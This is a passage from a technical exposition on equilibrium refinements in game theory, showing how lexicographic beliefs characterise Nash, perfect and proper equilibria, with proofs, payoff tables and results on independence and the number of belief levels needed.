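$$U_1(a)=\Big(\sum_b p^1_1(b)\,u_1(a,b),\ \dots,\ \sum_b p^1_K(b)\,u_1(a,b)\Big).$$

We define $U_2$ in the same way from $p^2$. The players compare these lists lexicographically, and $>_L$ means "better at the first level where the two lists differ".

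The strategies $(s_1,s_2)$ and the beliefs $(p^1,p^2)$ together form a *lexicographic Nash equilibrium* if

- the first levels match the strategies, so that $p^1_1=s_2$ and $p^2_1=s_1$, and
- every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is lexicographically optimal for that player, so that no other pure strategy has a better list.

Blume and colleagues read the second condition as knowledge of rationality. Player 1's first-level belief is the same as player 2's strategy, so it gives positive probability only to strategies that are optimal for player 2. Neither condition restricts what the players believe at later levels.

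The first levels of the beliefs already specify the strategies, so we could define the equilibrium by the beliefs alone. Nobody would then have to randomise. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player could pick a side, and the probabilities of one half would express the other player's uncertainty about which side it was. Blume and colleagues see this as an advantage, but they keep the strategies to make comparison with the usual definitions easier.

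Their first theorem is that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when some pair of beliefs makes it a lexicographic Nash equilibrium. If the profile is a Nash equilibrium, we can give each player a single-level belief equal to the other's strategy, and lexicographic optimality is then ordinary optimality. Conversely, a lexicographically optimal strategy must maximise the expected payoff at level 1, where the belief is the opponent's actual strategy, so it is a best reply.

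Later levels can therefore rule out a Nash equilibrium but never create a new one. In the original entry game, an incumbent whose belief has Out as its only level can plan to fight, but one whose belief has Enter as a second level cannot.

### Full support gives perfect equilibrium

The second theorem is that a profile in a two-player game is a perfect equilibrium exactly when some pair of full-support beliefs makes it a lexicographic Nash equilibrium.

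Suppose first that we have such beliefs. The conversion from beliefs to trembles gives mixing weights $r(n)$, going to zero, for which the nested mixture $r(n)\,\square\,p^1$ ranks player 1's pure strategies as $p^1$ does. Because $p^1$ has full support, each mixture is a fully mixed strategy of player 2, and the mixtures converge to $p^1_1=s_2$. Every pure strategy that player 1 uses in $s_1$ is lexicographically optimal, so it is a best reply to every mixture in the sequence, and so is $s_1$. The same argument applies to player 2, so $(s_1,s_2)$ is perfect.

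Now suppose that $(s_1,s_2)$ is perfect. Then $s_1$ is a best reply both to $s_2$ and to some fully mixed strategy $t_2$. We give player 1 the belief with levels $(s_2,t_2)$, which has full support because $t_2$ is fully mixed. Since $s_1$ maximises the expected payoff at both levels, it is lexicographically optimal. We construct player 2's belief in the same way. Blume and colleagues use this argument for the second half, but prove the first half by showing that both strategies are admissible, which is enough in a two-player game.

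The proof shows that two levels are always enough for perfection. We choose $t_2$ only to justify what player 1 does, so it need not make sense as a description of player 2. In the entry game with Blunder, the incumbent's belief can have the levels Out, Blunder and Enter, in that order. Yield then has the list (3, 0, 2) and Fight has (3, 1, 0), so Fight is optimal. The entrant's belief can be Fight and then Yield, which makes Out optimal. Both beliefs have full support, so (Out, Fight) is perfect, even though the incumbent considers the ruinous Blunder infinitely more likely than Enter.

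### Respect for preferences gives proper equilibrium

A pair of beliefs *respects preferences* if, for each player $j$ with opponent $i$ and every two pure strategies $a$ and $b$ of player $j$,

$$U_j(b)>_L U_j(a)\quad\text{implies that } p^i \text{ makes } b \text{ infinitely more likely than } a.$$

If you prefer one of your strategies to another, I must consider the better one infinitely more likely. The incumbent's belief in the last example breaks this rule, because the entrant prefers Enter to Blunder at every level.

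Respect for preferences implies the optimality requirement in the definition of lexicographic Nash equilibrium. A better strategy would have to be infinitely more likely, and no strategy is infinitely more likely than one with positive probability at level 1. Respect for preferences also restricts the order of strategies that nobody uses, which the optimality requirement leaves open.

The condition does not restrict the order of strategies between which a player is indifferent. The opponent's belief may give two such strategies positive probability at the same level, or make either one infinitely more likely than the other. So if the opponent's belief makes $b$ infinitely more likely than $a$, then $b$ is at least as good for the player as $a$, but not necessarily better.

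The third theorem is that a profile in a two-player game is proper exactly when it is a lexicographic Nash equilibrium for some pair of beliefs that has full support and respects preferences.

We could choose the second levels for a perfect equilibrium one player at a time, but for a proper equilibrium we have to choose the two players' beliefs together. Player 1's belief about player 2 has to respect player 2's ranking of strategies, and that ranking depends on player 2's belief about player 1, which has to respect player 1's ranking in turn. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium, so such beliefs always exist.

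### A game that separates the three concepts

Blume and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a symmetric game, and Asheim (1999), in *Proper Consistency*, returns to it:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). M weakly dominates T and C weakly dominates L, so full-support beliefs rule out (T, L).

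To support (M, C), let player 1 hold the levels C, L, R and player 2 the levels M, T, B, with each level giving probability 1 to one strategy. Player 1's payoffs are then:

| | Level 1 (C) | Level 2 (L) | Level 3 (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

M and B give player 1 the same expected payoff at the first level, and M gives a higher one at the second. By symmetry, C is optimal for player 2. The beliefs have full support, so (M, C) is perfect.

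These beliefs do not respect preferences, because player 1 ranks the strategies M, B, T, while player 2's belief orders them M, T, B. If we correct player 2's belief to M, B, T, then C gives player 2 the payoff list (2, 2, 1) and R gives (2, 3, 0). Player 2 should therefore play R, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

No other beliefs make (M, C) proper. In any beliefs that support it, player 1's first level is C and player 2's is M. Against C, player 1 gets 2 from B and 1 from T, so properness requires player 2 to treat B as infinitely more likely than T. For player 2, C and R give the same payoff against M, R gives 1 more against B, and C gives 1 more against T. C and R therefore tie at every level before B appears, because those levels contain only M. At the first level where B appears, T still has probability zero, so R does better than C, and C is not optimal for player 2.

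The equilibrium (B, R) is supported if player 1's belief has levels R, C, L and player 2's has levels B, M, T, each ordered from most to least likely. Against R, player 1 gets 3 from B, 2 from M and 1 from T, so player 2's belief respects player 1's preferences. By symmetry, player 1's belief respects player 2's preferences, so (B, R) is proper.

L is player 2's most likely mistake in the belief that supports (M, C), but the least likely in the belief that supports (B, R). Which actions are unlikely depends on the equilibrium under consideration, as Blume and colleagues remarked in the paper that introduced LPSs.

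These arguments start from a given equilibrium, in which each player knows the other's belief. Asheim separates that assumption from the requirement that beliefs have full support and respect preferences. In this game we can drop the assumption and suppose only that both players' beliefs meet the requirement, that each player is certain that the other's do, that each is certain that the other is certain of it, and so on.

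1. Full support makes player 1 prefer M to T and player 2 prefer C to L, because of weak dominance.
2. Player 1 respects player 2's preference, and so considers C infinitely more likely than L. T beats B only against L, so player 1 prefers B to T. By the same reasoning, player 2 prefers R to L.
3. Player 1 must now consider R infinitely more likely than L as well. B and M tie against C, B is better against R, and M is better only against L. So player 1 prefers B to M, and player 2 likewise prefers R to C.

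Each player has worked out the other's complete ranking, and (B, R) follows. Asheim calls a strategy *properly rationalizable* if it is optimal for some player who reasons in this way. Frank Schuhmacher had earlier defined the same concept with trembles. Under the weaker assumption that each player is certain only that the other is cautious and rational, the players can rule out T and L, but not M and C.

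Asheim proves that every pure strategy used in a proper equilibrium of a two-player game is properly rationalizable. But two players who reason this way may not reach the same equilibrium. Suppose two people each choose between two meeting places, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either place is a strict equilibrium, and therefore a proper one, so each person can justify either choice. They may still go to different places. To reach a proper equilibrium, they also need correct beliefs about each other, which respect for preferences does not guarantee.

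### From beliefs to ε-proper profiles

To prove the third theorem, we start with beliefs that have full support and respect preferences and build ε-proper profiles from them. We let each player's mistakes be what the other player believes them to be.

Choose a small number $\delta$ and set every mixing weight equal to it. Let player 2 play the nested mixture of player 1's belief, and let player 1 play the nested mixture of player 2's:

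$$\hat s_2=r\,\square\,p^1,\qquad \hat s_1=r\,\square\,p^2,\qquad r=(\delta,\delta,\dots).$$

Both strategies are fully mixed, because the beliefs have full support. When $\delta$ is small enough, player 2 ranks pure strategies against $\hat s_1$ exactly as under $p^2$, ties included. There are only finitely many pairs to compare, so one value of $\delta$ works for all of them.

Suppose that $a$ is worse for player 2 than $b$ against $\hat s_1$. Then it is also worse under $p^2$, and since $p^1$ respects preferences, $b$ first appears in $p^1$ at some level $k$ and $a$ appears only later. Let $m$ be the smallest positive probability anywhere in the two beliefs. Level $k$ has weight at least $\delta^{k-1}(1-\delta)$ in the mixture, so $\hat s_2(b)$ is at least $\delta^{k-1}(1-\delta)m$. All the levels after $k$ together have weight $\delta^k$, so $\hat s_2(a)$ is at most $\delta^k$. Hence

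$$\frac{\hat s_2(a)}{\hat s_2(b)}\le\frac{\delta}{(1-\delta)\,m}.$$

The same bound holds for player 1, so the profile is ε-proper with $\varepsilon=\delta/((1-\delta)m)$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, so does $\varepsilon$, and the profile converges to the first levels of the two beliefs, which are the equilibrium strategies.

For the equilibrium (B, R), each level contains a single strategy, so $m=1$. With $\delta=0.1$, player 2 plays R, C and L with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Player 1 then expects 2.88 from B, 1.99 from M and 1 from T, and plays B, M and T with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The largest ratio of a worse strategy's probability to a better one's is 1/9, for T to M, which equals $\varepsilon$ in the formula.

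If we do the same with the beliefs that support (M, C), player 1 plays M, T and B with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Player 1's payoffs are 1.91 from M, 1.83 from B and 1 from T. M is the best reply given the trembles, but player 1 plays T nine times as often as B, even though B gives a higher payoff. Making $\delta$ smaller increases this ratio.

### From ε-proper profiles to beliefs

Suppose $s=(s_1,s_2)$ is proper, so that some sequence of $\varepsilon(n)$-proper profiles $s(n)$ converges to it with $\varepsilon(n)\to 0$. We can extract an LPS from any sequence of probability distributions on a finite set if we pass to a subsequence. We extract player 1's belief $p^1$ from $s_2(n)$ and player 2's belief $p^2$ from $s_1(n)$ along the same subsequence. Blume and colleagues extract one LPS from the joint distribution of both players' strategies and then split it, which gives beliefs with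 the same properties.

The beliefs have full support because every $s(n)$ is fully mixed, and their first levels are the limits $s_2$ and $s_1$. We still need to show that they respect preferences.

Suppose they do not. Then one player, say player 2, strictly prefers some strategy $b$ to another strategy $a$, but $b$ is not infinitely more likely than $a$ under $p^1$. Each $s_1(n)$ is a nested mixture of $p^2$ with weights going to zero, so for large enough $n$, $b$ is also better than $a$ against $s_1(n)$. Since $s(n)$ is $\varepsilon(n)$-proper, the ratio $s_2(n)(a)/s_2(n)(b)$ is at most $\varepsilon(n)$, so it goes to zero.

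But $a$ first appears in $p^1$ at some level $k$, and $b$ appears no earlier. If $r_1,r_2,\dots$ are the mixing weights for $s_2(n)$, then $s_2(n)(b)$ is at most $r_1\cdots r_{k-1}$, the total weight of level $k$ and all later levels. Level $k$ gives $a$ at least $r_1\cdots r_{k-1}(1-r_k)\,p^1_k(a)$. (If $k$ is the last level, the factor $1-r_k$ drops out.) The ratio $s_2(n)(a)/s_2(n)(b)$ is therefore at least $(1-r_k)\,p^1_k(a)$, which tends to $p^1_k(a)>0$. This contradicts the previous paragraph, so the beliefs respect preferences. Every strategy used in $s$ has positive probability at the first level of the other player's beliefs and is therefore lexicographically optimal, which completes the proof.

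### Why the levels must sometimes overlap

In the beliefs for (M, C) and (B, R), no strategy appears at more than one level. The game with the unused column R, where both players mix evenly over two strategies, does not allow this. Player 1's payoffs in it are:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **B** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The even mixtures are the only equilibrium, so player 1's first-level belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and T and B must also tie at every later level.

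T does better than B by 2 against L and R, and worse by 2 against C. If a later level gives the three columns probabilities $q_L$, $q_C$ and $q_R$, indifference requires

$$2q_L-2q_C+2q_R=0.$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $q_C$ must be 1/2. For the second level, Blume and colleagues choose (0, 1/2, 1/2), but (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) would also work.

Mixing the levels (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), with weight $\delta$ on the second, gives a tremble in which L has probability $(1-\delta)/2$, C has probability 1/2 and R has probability $\delta/2$. T is better than B against both L and R, so when R becomes slightly more likely, L must become less likely by the same amount to keep player 1 indifferent. If player 1 believed that mistakes towards R came equally from L and C, player 1 would strictly prefer T.

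We can separate the levels by adding a column C′ that duplicates C. Player 1's first level can then put probability 1/2 on each of L and C, and the second can put 1/2 on each of C′ and R. Player 2 is indifferent between C and C′, so player 1 may consider one infinitely more likely than the other without violating respect for preferences. The overlap therefore depends partly on how finely we describe player 2's options, but a theory that prohibited overlapping levels would have no solution for the original game.

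### Deleting the worst strategies

By a corollary of the third theorem, a proper equilibrium stays proper when all of one player's least-preferred strategies are deleted from the game. If the beliefs in a lexicographic Nash equilibrium have full support and respect preferences, then the same equilibrium strategies, with suitably shortened beliefs, form an equilibrium of this kind in the smaller game.

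Suppose we delete player 2's least preferred strategies. (If player 2 is indifferent among all strategies, there is nothing to delete.) Player 1's belief respects player 2's preferences, so every remaining strategy appears in it before any deleted one. We can therefore cut off player 1's belief just before the level where a deleted strategy first appears, and the levels left still cover every remaining strategy. Player 2's belief and ranking of the remaining strategies stay the same. Player 1 may lose a level that broke a tie, so a strict preference can turn into indifference, but no preference can reverse. Player 1's optimal strategies therefore remain optimal, and player 2's belief still respects player 1's preferences.

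Cutting the list off matters because conditioning each level on the remaining strategies can fail to support the equilibrium. In the game with the overlapping levels, R is player 2's least preferred strategy. Conditioning the levels (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) on R not being played gives (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the second level breaks player 1's tie in favour of B. Cutting the list off before R appears leaves only (1/2, 1/2), which supports the equilibrium.

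Blume and colleagues compare the corollary with a property of Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets. If a strategy is not a best reply in any equilibrium of a stable set, we can delete it, and the set will still contain a stable set of the smaller game. We can delete such strategies in any order, whereas the corollary allows us to delete only from the bottom of a player's ranking.

This explains what happened in the game with the safe payoff of 2. In the proper equilibrium (Stay out, R), player 2's belief has the levels "Stay out", "Enter, then D" and "Enter, then U", because they give player 1 expected payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. The corollary lets us delete U, and R remains optimal for player 2 because only D can then follow entry. If we delete D first, player 2's belief loses its middle level, so player 2 expects U after entry and switches to L. Proper equilibrium therefore depends on dominated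 strategies when they separate a player's better mistakes from worse ones.

### The contrast with sequential equilibrium

Like lexicographic Nash equilibrium, Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, and it rules out some Nash equilibria by restricting the beliefs. Blume and colleagues point out that sequential equilibrium would allow every Nash equilibrium if players could hold any belief at an information set, even one that gave positive probability to points outside it, just as lexicographic Nash equilibrium does when later levels are unrestricted.

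Players in a sequential equilibrium, by contrast, consult a later belief only after play has contradicted the earlier one. Blume argues that waiting for a contradiction can make even a single decision maker inconsistent. Suppose chance selects A, B or C, and a person chooses between R and L without seeing the selection. After L, if chance selected A or B, the person learns that it was not C and chooses again from several options. If chance selected C, every plan pays 1. The person is at first certain that chance selected C, and has a second belief that gives A probability 1/3 and B probability 2/3. Under the second belief, R is better than any plan that starts with L.

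Someone who consults the second belief only when needed is indifferent between R and L at the start, and may choose L. But they are not indifferent among the options that follow L, so the event "A or B" matters to them. R is better if that event occurs and just as good if C occurs, so Savage's sure-thing principle, a standard axiom of rational choice, requires them to prefer R. A lexicographic decision maker does prefer R, because they use the second belief to break the tie before making the first choice.

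Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1997) explain in *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?* that properness requires strategies to be optimal all along the sequence of trembles, while sequential equilibrium requires this only in the limit. An unlikely event can break a tie along the sequence, where it still has positive probability, but in the limit its probability is zero and it matters only to a player who finds that it has happened. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026) use ranked probabilities in this second way. They define an equilibrium for game trees in which players may adopt any common belief after an event of probability zero, including the belief that earlier mistakes were correlated.

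## What changes with three or more players?

With three or more players, a player may believe that the opponents' mistakes are correlated, and two players may disagree about a third player's mistakes. Neither can happen in a two-player game, where each player has only one opponent. The definitions of perfect and proper equilibrium rule out both possibilities, because every player faces the same trembles and different players tremble independently. Admissibility doesn't impose these restrictions, so it guarantees that an equilibrium is perfect in two-player games but not in larger ones.

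### An admissible equilibrium that is not perfect

Suppose players 2 and 3 each choose between Good and Bad, and each gets 1 from Good and 0 from Bad whatever the others do. They play Bad only by mistake. Player 1 chooses T or B and gets the following payoffs:

| | Neither errs | Only player 2 errs | Only player 3 errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

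Good strictly dominates Bad, so players 2 and 3 play Good in every Nash equilibrium. Player 1 then gets 1 from either T or B, so (B, Good, Good) is an equilibrium. B is admissible because T and every mixture that includes T do worse than B when players 2 and 3 both play Bad.

Now let players 2 and 3 err independently, with probabilities $e_2$ and $e_3$. T's lead over B is

$$e_2(1-e_3)+e_3(1-e_2)-e_2e_3=e_2+e_3-3e_2e_3,$$

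which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 2/3. Near the equilibrium, T is therefore player 1's only best reply, whatever the trembles. (T, Good, Good) is the only perfect equilibrium, although B is admissible too.

The proof that admissibility is enough with two players mixes a fully mixed strategy, with small weight, into the opponent's equilibrium strategy. This reduces the probability of every mistake by the same factor, so it does not change which strategy does best against the mistakes. With more than one opponent, the same step makes joint errors rarer relative to single errors, which can change which strategy does best. For example, B is a best reply if each of two opponents errs with probability 0.9, since the chance of a joint error is then 0.81 and the chance of exactly one error is 0.18. If each opponent uses that strategy only one time in ten and the equilibrium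 strategy otherwise, each errs with probability 0.09. The chance of a joint error falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0081, while the chance of exactly one error falls only slightly, to about 0.16.

B is optimal only if joint errors are at least as likely as single ones. This could happen if players 2 and 3 follow the same printed instructions, which contain a misprint with probability $\varepsilon$, while each errs alone with probability only $\varepsilon^2$. B then leads T by $\varepsilon-2\varepsilon^2$. As a lexicographic belief, player 1's levels are "neither errs", "both err" and "exactly one errs", with the last split evenly between the two opponents. B has the payoff list (1, 1, 0) and T has (1, 0, 1), so B is optimal under a belief with full support. *Perfect equilibrium and lexicographic beliefs* (Govindan and Klumpp, 2002) explains that, in general, an admissible strategy need only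 be a best reply to some fully mixed belief, which may be correlated, whereas perfection requires trembles that are uncorrelated across players.

The unreasonable equilibria of Selten's Horse fail to be perfect for the same reason. In these equilibria, player 2's choice is optimal only if player 3 is likely to tremble whenever player 1 does, which independent trembles rule out.

### Agreement about a third player

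A different game shows why the players' beliefs also have to agree. Player 3 has a strictly dominant strategy and two inferior ones, X and Y. Player 1 can accept a bet that pays 1 if player 3 plays X and loses 2 if player 3 plays Y. Player 2 can accept a bet that pays 1 on Y and loses 2 on X. Both bets pay nothing if player 3 plays the dominant strategy, so players 1 and 2 both accepting is an equilibrium.

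Accepting is admissible for both player 1 and player 2. Player 1 may think that X is the more likely mistake, and player 2 may think that Y is. But if player 3 trembles to X with probability $x$ and to Y with probability $y$, player 1 should accept only if $x\ge 2y$ and player 2 only if $y\ge 2x$. No positive numbers satisfy both conditions, so the equilibrium is not perfect. Correlation does not cause this failure, because each bet depends only on player 3's action.

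Blume and colleagues exclude such disagreements by adapting an assumption from Robert Aumann's work on ordinary beliefs. Players satisfy the *Common Prior Assumption* if all their beliefs follow from a single LPS over the strategies of all players. To find player $i$'s belief, we sum the probabilities at each level of this common LPS over player $i$'s own strategies, which leaves a distribution over the other players' strategies.

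Van Damme points out that anyone who reads a profile of mixed strategies as a description of beliefs already assumes this kind of agreement, since the profile contains only one belief about each player. *When lexicographically undominated strategies yield perfect equilibria* (Jinushi, 2026) compares perfect equilibrium in game trees with a concept of Akira Okada's that lets each player have their own beliefs about future errors. If no path through the tree has more than two decision points, every profile that satisfies Okada's concept is perfect, so assuming agreement excludes none of these profiles.

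The belief about misprinted instructions satisfies the Common Prior Assumption. The common LPS can put (B, Good, Good) first, then (B, Bad, Bad), then an even split between the two profiles in which player 1 plays B and one opponent errs, and finally all the profiles with T. This LPS has full support and the beliefs that follow from it also respect preferences, so only independence rules out (B, Good, Good).

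### What independence means for ranked beliefs

With ordinary probabilities, two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, or equivalently if learning about one does not change one's view of the other. Blume and colleagues show that for an LPS, three definitions that used to be equivalent come apart:

- *S-independence* requires only the first level to be a product distribution.
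- Their *preference axiom* requires that learning what one opponent has done never changes how the player ranks bets on the others.
- *Strong independence* requires that some single distribution with infinitesimal probabilities represents the player's preferences and is a product distribution.

Strong independence implies the preference axiom, and the preference axiom implies S-independence. Neither implication holds in reverse.

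Every lexicographic Nash equilibrium satisfies S-independence, because the first level of each belief comes from the other players' mixed strategies. S-independence therefore puts no limit on beliefs about mistakes. The belief about misprints satisfies it but violates the preference axiom. Under this belief, player 1 expects player 2 to have played the same action as player 3, whether that is Good or Bad. The preference axiom would require player 1 to expect Good from player 2 in both cases. An error by one player would then be infinitely more likely than errors by both, and T would be optimal.

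The preference axiom is enough for that game but not for every game. Blume and colleagues use an example of Myerson's, in which one opponent chooses a row and another a column. The belief gives each pair the following probability, where $\varepsilon$ is infinitesimal and the top-left pair has all the probability that remains:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | the rest | $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon^2$ |
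| **B** | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon^3$ |
| **C** | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon^3$ | $\varepsilon^4$ |

In every row, a is infinitely more likely than b, and b is infinitely more likely than c. Learning the row therefore never changes how the player ranks bets on the column, and vice versa, so the axiom holds. But no product distribution represents these preferences. The table makes (A, c) twice as likely as (C, a), and (B, a) exactly as likely as (A, b). With a product distribution, we could multiply these two ratios to show that (B, c) is twice as likely as (C, b). The table makes them equally likely, and the player's bets can reveal the difference.

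The definition of strong independence refers to "some" distribution because two distributions can lead to exactly the same choices even when only one of them satisfies independence. Halpern gives an example that amounts to two opponents who each err with infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$. Their errors are independent if the probability that both err is $\varepsilon^2$, but not if it is $\varepsilon^3$. In either case a joint error is infinitely less likely than a single one, so the player ranks every pair of bets the same way.

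Blume and colleagues also give a test that uses only ordinary probabilities. An LPS $p$ is strongly independent exactly when there are mixing weights $r(n)$, converging to zero, for which every nested mixture $r(n)\,\square\,p$ is a product distribution. They call the equivalence straightforward, but Halpern could prove it only under the extra condition that the number system containing the infinitesimals shares all the first-order properties of the real numbers. The theorems about equilibrium rely on the sequence of mixtures itself, so they do not need the equivalence if we define strong independence by this test.

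### The theorems for any number of players

Blume and colleagues prove three theorems of the same form. In each, a profile is an equilibrium of the stated kind exactly when it is a lexicographic Nash equilibrium for some beliefs that meet the conditions marked:

| | Full support | Common prior | Strong independence | Respect for preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium in admissible strategies** | ✓ | | | |
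| **Perfect equilibrium** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| **Proper equilibrium** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

With two players, the middle two conditions are unnecessary.

The proof for perfect equilibrium shows what each condition does. Suppose first that suitable beliefs exist. They come from one common LPS $p$, and strong independence gives weights $r(n)$ that make every mixture $r(n)\,\square\,p$ a product of mixed strategies, one per player. We use these strategies as the trembles. As in a two-player game, they are fully mixed and converge to the equilibrium strategies. Because the prior is common, mixing player $i$'s own belief with the same weights gives the product of the other players' trembles. A strategy that is lexicographically optimal for player $i$ is therefore a best reply to the trembles when $n$ is large enough.

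For the other direction, we start from trembles that support a perfect equilibrium. Multiplying the players' strategies gives a sequence of distributions over strategy profiles. We extract an LPS from this sequence, as in a two-player game, and derive everyone's beliefs from it, so the players share a common prior. Strong independence also holds, because every distribution in the sequence is a product. The proof for proper equilibrium adds the two-player argument about respecting preferences.

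Blume and colleagues prove that Selten's and Myerson's definitions require strong independence, but they question whether rational players should satisfy it. They call it stringent and "perhaps not totally compelling from a decision-theoretic perspective". The preference axiom is easier to justify in decision theory because it concerns only choices, but it is too weak to guarantee that an equilibrium is proper. They note that Myerson's table can be turned into a game with an equilibrium that is not proper, even though the supporting beliefs have full support, respect preferences, share a common prior and satisfy the axiom. They left open which equilibria the axiom would select if it replaced strong independence.

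The usual defence of independence is that the players choose separately and cannot coordinate. This means that one player's slip does not cause another's, but a third person may still have reason to treat the slips as related, because that person may be unsure about something that affects both, such as the instructions in the first game. Van Damme assumes independent beliefs when he derives Nash equilibrium from a theory of rational play, but he reports that a referee thought correlated beliefs were more relevant.

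### Beliefs about one player at a time

Govindan and Klumpp accept independence but object to how Blume and colleagues express it. An LPS over whole strategy profiles resembles an outside observer's view of the game, and it may not be possible to reconstruct it from the beliefs about individual players that it implies. In the game with T and B, suppose that player 1's first-level belief is that neither opponent errs. The second level could give probability 1/2 to neither erring and 1/2 to both erring, or it could give 1/2 to each opponent erring alone. In both cases, each opponent errs with probability 1/2, but B is optimal in the first case and T in the second.

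They therefore start with a separate LPS $\rho_j$ for each player $j$, over that player's own pure strategies. All the other players share it as their ranked list of theories about what $j$ will do. It is convenient here to number the levels from 0. To obtain level $k$ of player $i$'s belief about everyone else, we choose one level from each opponent's list so that the level numbers add up to $k$, multiply the distributions, and average over all the ways of doing this:

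$$q_i^k\;\propto\sum_{\sum_{j\ne i}k_j=k}\ \prod_{j\neq i}\rho_j^{k_j}.$$

In the game with T and B, suppose players 2 and 3 each have Good at level 0 and Bad at level 1. Player 1's belief has "neither errs" at level 0, an even split between the two single errors at level 1, and "both err" at level 2. T has the payoff list (1, 1, 0) and B has (1, 0, 1), so T is optimal, as it should be. Two errors require two steps down the lists, so a joint error cannot come before either single error.

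The equal weights at level 1 look arbitrary, since player 2 might err three times as often as player 3. We can represent that by changing player 3's level 1 to Good with probability 2/3 and Bad with probability 1/3. Level 1 of player 1's belief then gives probability 1/2 to player 2 erring alone, 1/6 to player 3 erring alone, and 1/3 to neither erring, in which case T and B tie. Govindan and Klumpp prove that, in general, every independent LPS is equivalent to one that the formula produces. Here, an LPS is independent if it has an equivalent product distribution whose probabilities are ratios of polynomials in a single infinitesimal. This definition is slightly narrower than strong independence, which allows other number systems.

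Separate lists also suit the way economists use perfect equilibrium. When a model has several perfect equilibria, economists often choose among them by asking whether the supporting beliefs are plausible. It is easier to judge how one player might deviate from equilibrium than to judge a ranking of whole strategy profiles.

### How many levels are enough?

Selten's definition asks for an infinite sequence of trembles, so checking it directly would take infinitely many steps. Govindan and Klumpp replace the sequence with finite lists. They prove that there are numbers $\ell\le K$, which depend only on how many players and strategies the game has, such that a profile $s$ is perfect exactly when some LPS for each player satisfies these conditions:

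- level 0 is the player's strategy in $s$,
- every pure strategy of the player has positive probability somewhere in levels 0 to $\ell$, and
- no strategy does better than $s_i$ for any player $i$ in a lexicographic comparison of levels 0 to $K$ of that player's belief about the others.

The proof turns each list into trembles by giving strategy $a$ of player $j$ a probability proportional to $\rho_j^0(a)+t\rho_j^1(a)+t^2\rho_j^2(a)+\cdots$ for a small positive number $t$. The difference in payoff between two strategies then has the same sign as a polynomial in $t$. When $t$ is small, that is the sign of the polynomial's first nonzero coefficient, so comparing payoffs amounts to a lexicographic comparison. In the game with T and B, T's payoff minus B's is proportional to $2t-t^2$.

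Two results from the geometry of polynomials make the number of levels finite. The first shows that if $s$ is perfect, some smooth path of trembles leads to it along which no probability shrinks faster than a fixed power of $t$, and this power gives $\ell$. The second, Łojasiewicz's inequality, limits how small a polynomial can be at a given distance from the points where it is zero. If $s_i$ ties with other strategies through level $K$, any payoff differences beyond that level are so small that they must be exactly zero at some nearby trembles, and therefore they cannot matter.

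Govindan and Klumpp proved that such numbers exist but did not compute them. Using newer versions of the two results, Callejas, Govindan and Pahl (2021), in *A finite characterization of perfect equilibria*, found values that work. For a game with $N\geq 3$ players and $\kappa$ pure strategies in total, let $d=N-1$ and

$$Z=(2d+6)(2d+5)^{\kappa-1},\qquad D=5\big(\kappa(2d+4)+2\big)Z.$$

Then one can take

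$$\ell=2d\,(ZD)^2(1+Z),\qquad K=d\,(6d-3)^{2\kappa-1}\,\ell.$$

For three players with two strategies each, $\ell$ is about $1.8\times10^{34}$ and $K$ is about $1.1\times10^{45}$. Two-player games need only one level after level 0. In those games, the trembles against which a given strategy is optimal satisfy linear inequalities, so a straight line of such trembles leads to the equilibrium. The same holds for games with more players if each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. In general, payoffs contain products of different players' probabilities, like $e_2e_3$ in the first example, so the path to the equilibrium may have to curve.

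The numbers are upper bounds, and possibly no game needs that many levels. Callejas and colleagues expect that the bounds can be lowered, because the geometric results cover all polynomials, while expected payoffs are a special kind, linear in each player's strategy taken separately. The bounds reduce the question of whether a profile is perfect to whether a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution, which a computer can decide in finitely many steps. Strong independence, as Blume and colleagues state it, offers no such finite check. A similar characterisation holds for proper equilibrium, with the added requirement that the lists respect preferences.

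The probabilities in the lists may be irrational even if all payoffs are whole numbers. With three players, a condition for indifference can require, say, that players 2 and 3 both choose a certain action with probability 1/2. If they are equally likely to choose it, each does so with probability $1/\sqrt2$. Some games with whole-number payoffs have no equilibrium in rational probabilities. But because the lists solve polynomial equations and inequalities with the payoffs as coefficients, their entries can always be chosen to be *algebraic numbers*, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. An algebraic number has an exact finite description, but Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, did not know whether a supporting belief always has a short one, and bounds of this size do not guarantee one.

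## What do the refinements imply for play in game trees?

The theorems about lexicographic beliefs concern payoff tables, where each player chooses a whole plan at once. Selten designed perfection for game trees, where players choose one move at a time and can make a mistake at any move. Mistakes in choosing a whole plan can lead to different equilibria than mistakes at individual moves.

### Slips in plans and slips in moves

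An equilibrium of a game tree is *normal-form perfect* if it survives some trembles in the players' whole plans. It is *extensive-form perfect* if it survives some independent trembles at every information set, as in Selten's agent normal form. Neither property implies the other.

The entry game with Blunder shows that a normal-form perfect equilibrium may not make sense in a game tree. Suppose the entrant first decides whether to go in, and then chooses between Enter and Blunder. The incumbent sees that the entrant did not stay out, but not whether it chose Enter or Blunder.

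```
Entrant
├── Out ─────────────────────────── (1, 3)
└── In ─── Entrant
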